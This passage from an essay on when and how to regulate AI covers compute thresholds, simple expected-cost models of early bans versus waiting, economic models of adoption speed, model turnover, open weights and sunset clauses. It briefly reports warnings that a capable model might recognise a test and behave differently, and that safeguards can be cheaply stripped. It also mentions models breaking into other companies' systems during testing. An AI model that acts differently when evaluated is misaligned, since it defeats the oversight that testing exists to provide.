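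The compute threshold has also become outdated. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still described 10^26 operations as above the frontier in March 2025. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10^26, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026), so their laws do not treat those Claude models as frontier models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25, the EU's figure.

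A fixed threshold can also cover too much. As more companies can afford large training runs, more models cross it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would exempt more of the efficient models, while lowering it enough to cover them would also cover many mediocre ones.

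### When waiting is the better bet

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of lock-in affect timing. Suppose lawmakers can ban a capability now, before anyone has it, or wait and see. The capability is harmful with probability p. An unrestricted harmful capability does H = 100 units of damage, and a ban on a harmless one forfeits C = 10 units of benefits. If lawmakers wait and the capability proves harmful, they can still pass a rollback with probability q, and a rollback prevents all the damage.

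An early ban is a mistake only if the capability is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Waiting is a mistake only if the capability is harmful and the rollback fails, so its expected cost is p(1 − q)H. Waiting is therefore better only if

q > 1 − (1 − p)C ÷ (pH).

If the chance of harm is 10%, an early ban loses 9 units on average and waiting loses 10(1 − q), where q is the chance that a rollback passes, so waiting is better if q is above 10%. If the chance of harm is 30%, the ban loses 7 units and waiting loses 30(1 − q), so waiting is better only if q is above about 77%. If the chance of harm is below one in eleven, waiting is better even if a rollback is impossible.

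The formula leaves out the chance that the early ban passes, r. Suppose that a failed attempt leaves lawmakers where they would have been if they had waited. Trying then costs r(1 − p)C + (1 − r)p(1 − q)H, which is lower than the cost of waiting exactly when (1 − p)C is lower than p(1 − q)H. This is the same condition as before, so r affects how much lawmakers gain by trying but not whether they gain. For example, if p is 0.3, q is 0.5, C is 10 and H is 100, waiting costs 15 units. Trying costs 7.8 if the ban has a 90% chance of passing and 13.4 if it has a 20% chance.

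Even if rules on future capabilities were much easier to pass than rollbacks, that alone would not show that lawmakers should act early. They also need to know how likely the harm is and how badly a rollback would fare.

The result depends on a failed attempt doing no damage. If a failure lowers the chance of a later rollback from 50% to 40%, because opponents have organised or legislators think they have settled the question, an early attempt is worthwhile only if it has at least a 27% chance of passing. A failed attempt could also help. Sweden's proposals on blinding lasers failed twice, but the work the Red Cross did afterwards was ready when the opportunity came.

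A similar question is whether passing a weak rule first leads to stronger ones later. MichaelDickens (2026) looked for evidence of this in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* and found it inconclusive. He wants a global ban on superintelligence, so he had reason to hope for a clearer answer.

The calculation leaves out the damage done before a rollback passes. If a harmful capability does 20 units of damage before lawmakers can act, and the chance of harm is 30%, waiting is better only if a rollback has more than a 96% chance of passing, up from 77%. At 24 units, waiting is worse even if a rollback is certain.

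It also assumes that a needless ban always causes the same loss, although the loss depends on how long the ban lasts. The next table shows how likely a successful rollback must be for waiting to be better, for three sizes of that loss.

| Chance of harm | Legislature soon lifts a needless ban (C = 4) | Standard case (C = 10) | Needless ban lasts for decades (C = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 10% | Waiting is always better |
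| 30% | 91% | 77% | 30% |
| 50% | 96% | 90% | 70% |

Once a technology is locked in, a rollback is less likely to pass, which is a reason to regulate early. But rules can also become locked in, and a needless ban does more harm when it is hard to repeal, which is a reason to wait. A legislature that can easily repeal its mistakes should therefore be more willing to act early than one that cannot.

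### How fast to adopt a risky technology

A ban is the extreme case of a more general choice about how fast a technology should spread. MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy of many sectors that can each switch to a new technology. The new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful, in which case some sectors will be unable to switch back. The rate at which harm is discovered does not depend on how widely the technology is used, so each year without evidence of harm makes it less likely that the technology is harmful. For example, if the chance of harm starts at 30% and any harm would be discovered at a rate of 20% a year, the chance falls to about 14% after five years without such evidence.

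The best policy in their analysis is to adopt the technology first where it could do the least damage, and to speed up adoption as confidence grows. Without regulation, companies may adopt it too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set for each sector would correct this. If regulators cannot set such taxes, they may do better to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

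Acemoglu and Lensman also find that, after an initial period, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Its potential damage grows with its power, and most of its benefits are so far in the future that a short delay loses little of them.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, often reaches the opposite conclusion by changing one assumption. He assumes that people discover harm only by using the technology, and discover it sooner the more they use it, so holding the technology back also delays the discovery of any harm.

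An invented example in his framework has two periods, with the second counting 90% as much as the first. A technology brings 10 units of benefit in each period, but there is a 26% chance that it also does 40 units of damage. Full use in the first period loses 0.4 units on average. If society can withdraw the technology afterwards, full use is still worthwhile, because society learns before the second period whether the technology is harmful. The total expected gain is about 6.3 units.

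If society cannot withdraw the technology, using it fully loses about 0.8 units over the two periods. The best policy is then to let it into about 47% of the economy at first, for an expected gain of 1.2 units. If laboratory tests could instead detect a harmful technology half the time without anybody using it, waiting one period for the tests would gain about 3.2 units, more than the partial release.

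The two papers disagree mainly about where people learn of harm, which for AI depends on the harm. OpenAI discovered during an internal test that its models could break into other companies' systems. The attachment that some users formed to GPT-4o, and the suicides that families blamed on it, became known only after millions of people had used it. Restricting dangerous hacking abilities before release therefore gives up less knowledge than restricting companion chatbots would. But the Centre for Future Generations warns that tests can miss dangers because a capable model might recognise a test and behave differently, and that somebody can strip out a model's safeguards after release for as little as $200.

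Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for both ways of learning. A company decides how far to expand a technology, and it may know more than the regulator and care less about harm. The regulator gets the best worst-case outcome by capping how far the technology can expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. A company that expands more slowly than the cap allows doesn't undermine the plan, because it may have private reasons for caution.

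Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among the policies with this worst-case guarantee, the moving cap is the only one that never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later. That would be valuable in an AI rule, but they assume a regulator who wants only what is best for society. The cases of power plants and the EU AI Act suggest that a movable cap will attract lobbying whenever officials consider moving it.

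### Turnover: why exempting old models may cost little

The Clean Air Act's exemption for old plants did so much damage because the plants ran for decades. Companies retire the AI models they run on their own servers much sooner. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, 25 months after releasing it, and GPT-4o lasted 21 months there. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet after about 16 months, though developers sometimes let business customers keep a model for longer.

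New versions now arrive even faster. A discussion under backslashN's LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), mentions versions of Anthropic's Opus model from 4.5, released in November 2025, to 5.5. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of many benchmarks had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before.

If a law exempted every model released before it took effect, most of the exempt hosted models would probably be retired within two or three years, so the exemption would win over current users with little loss of safety. It would not win over developers, because they need to sell the next model to stay in business.

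Replacing old models does not make people less dependent on what the models can do, however. A programmer who switches to a newer model can still have software written on request, and probably relies on this more with each switch. A law that let old models go out of use would be easy to live with, but one that required their successors to be less capable would be a large rollback. Business software also changes more slowly than the models inside it, so an exemption for it would last longer.

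Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the main exception. Their developers cannot retire them, so people can keep running and modifying them indefinitely. Most users will move to better models, but a model that could help somebody make a weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2036. An exemption that lets a developer publish a dangerous model's weights is therefore close to permanent, unlike an exemption for hosted models, which is temporary. This is a good reason to set rules for weights before they are released, even if other rules can wait.

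### The case for waiting

Someone can favour waiting and still think that AI is dangerous. Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, accepts that capable AI poses dangers and that governments can regulate its use, but he doubts that they can limit its development. Inspectors can look for uranium enrichment plants, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one forecasting the weather. He expects countries to break an agreement once keeping it meant giving up a military advantage, so democracies that complied would fall behind countries that cheated. People in every country who benefit from AI, among them doctors, farmers, teachers and programmers, would also oppose limits. If Koonin is right, an early ban would still have all its drawbacks but would prevent little of the harm, whereas the calculation above assumed that it would work perfectly.

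The number of possible dangers also matters. Suppose experts worry about ten capabilities, each with a 5% chance of being harmful. In the terms used above, the expected loss is 95 units from banning all ten in advance and at most 50 from waiting, even if no rollback ever passes. Advocates of early rules need to show which of the ten is much more likely to be harmful than the rest.

Lawmakers who wait can also write better rules. In 2024 hardly anyone could have told California's legislators that some of the most capable models of 2026 would need less than 10^26 operations. Illinois passed an audit requirement almost unanimously in 2026 after such requirements had failed elsewhere, and senators seriously negotiated over a power to block releases only after AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. Some rollbacks pass quickly when the harm is plain, as the EU's ban on nudifiers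 did. MichaelDickens, who favours early rules, concedes that weak ones might reduce support for strong ones later.

Safety research may also become more productive over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) analyses whether a pause for such research should come early or late in a technology's development. Findings about today's models may not apply to later ones. If half of what researchers learn becomes useless with each step up in capability, only a quarter survives two steps, which favours a later pause. But an early pause protects people during more of the development, so it is better if knowledge keeps its value and research is no more productive later.

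The strongest argument against waiting to regulate AI is that lawmakers may be unable to act later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when companies should adopt AI, explains that waiting is valuable when a company can see how the technology develops before making an investment it cannot recover. But it also cites a warning that this holds only if the company will be free to choose later and its losses in the meantime are limited. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders early on poor information can work better than closing them later on good information. Like an outbreak that has spread everywhere, a model whose weights are on thousands of computers is hard to contain.

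Some early rules could make waiting safer. Developers could be required to report incidents, test models before release, be able to shut them down and keep dangerous weights secure. These duties restrict little that users want, and they make a later rollback more likely to succeed. In the example with a 30% chance of harm, raising the chance of a successful rollback from 50% to 80% cuts the loss from waiting from 15 units to 6, which is less than the 7 units lost under an early ban. SB 53 and RAISE already impose some of these duties, although neither requires a developer to be able to shut a model down.

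### Designing rules that can age

Lawmakers can also write a rule so that a mistake about the future costs less.

A legislature can pass a rule early but have it take effect only when tests find a specified ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks. This guards against banning something harmless and against compute thresholds that miss efficient models. An early version of SB 1047 covered models likely to perform as well as those above its compute threshold, but legislators removed that clause by the summer of 2024 under pressure from industry.

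A triggered rule can be better than an immediate ban or waiting even if its tests make mistakes. Suppose the tests miss 20% of harmful capabilities and wrongly flag 20% of harmless ones. With a 30% chance of harm and a 50% chance of a later rollback, the triggered rule has an average loss of 4.4 units, compared with 7 for an immediate ban and 15 for waiting. If the tests miss half of the harmful capabilities, the average loss rises to 8.9, and the immediate ban is better.

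Developers have begun to discuss such triggers themselves. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He suggested pretraining loss as one measure, meaning how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss was a useful measure but had drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

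A trigger also needs to apply before release. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above the strongest one on sale. A rule that applied only to released models would not have covered any of the three.

An end date keeps an exemption from prolonging a product's use the way exemptions did for old coal plants. Developers of hosted models should hardly mind a two-year limit, since they will have replaced most of those models by then. The limit would mainly affect slow-changing business software, where an open-ended exemption does the most damage. The EU's 2030 deadline for public authorities' systems works this way.

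If a law exempts products already on sale when it takes effect, companies have a reason to rush products out beforehand, as critics feared when the EU moved its cut-off. Lawmakers can avoid this by fixing the cut-off on the day they announce the proposal, as the Clean Air Act did for new plants. A company that releases a model after that date cannot credibly claim that it relied on the old rules. But companies must then plan around a bill that may change or never pass, so the gap between announcement and enactment should be short.

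The rule for when an improved model loses its exemption should be based on the total change since the cut-off. If the limit were 15% per update, a developer could make five 10% improvements without losing the exemption, even though together they make the model 61% better. Security fixes and new safeguards should not count, so that developers aren't discouraged from making them.

An agency that can change a threshold can keep up with cheaper computing and better algorithms. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to keep its criteria for the most powerful models up to date, and that the Commission can place a model in that category regardless of how much compute it used. EPA had no such power under the Acid Rain Program, so it could not lower the cap on sulfur dioxide when evidence of harm accumulated.

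But a rule that officials can easily adjust may also be easy to weaken. Kolt and colleagues compare the EU's law, which is hard to amend as a whole but lets officials update some parts, with President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which a later president could revoke alone. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Lawmakers could put the main duties in statute and let an agency change only the numbers. They could also let the agency tighten a threshold quickly but require a public hearing before it loosens one.

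A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. If the Red Flag Act had needed renewal every ten years, Parliament would have had to vote to keep its speed limits in 1875, 1885 and 1895, and carmakers might have opposed the third renewal.

A sunset clause on a future-capability rule can remove protection at the worst time. Several great powers declined to renew the five-year ban of 1899 on bombing from balloons once aircraft had become practical. Congress has renewed its clause against edited embryos every year, but few companies have wanted the procedure. A sunset clause works well while nobody wants the forbidden thing, but once people do, it gives them their best chance to end the ban. For a capability that could do catastrophic harm, it would be safer to require a regular public review and keep the rule in force unless lawmakers vote to end it.
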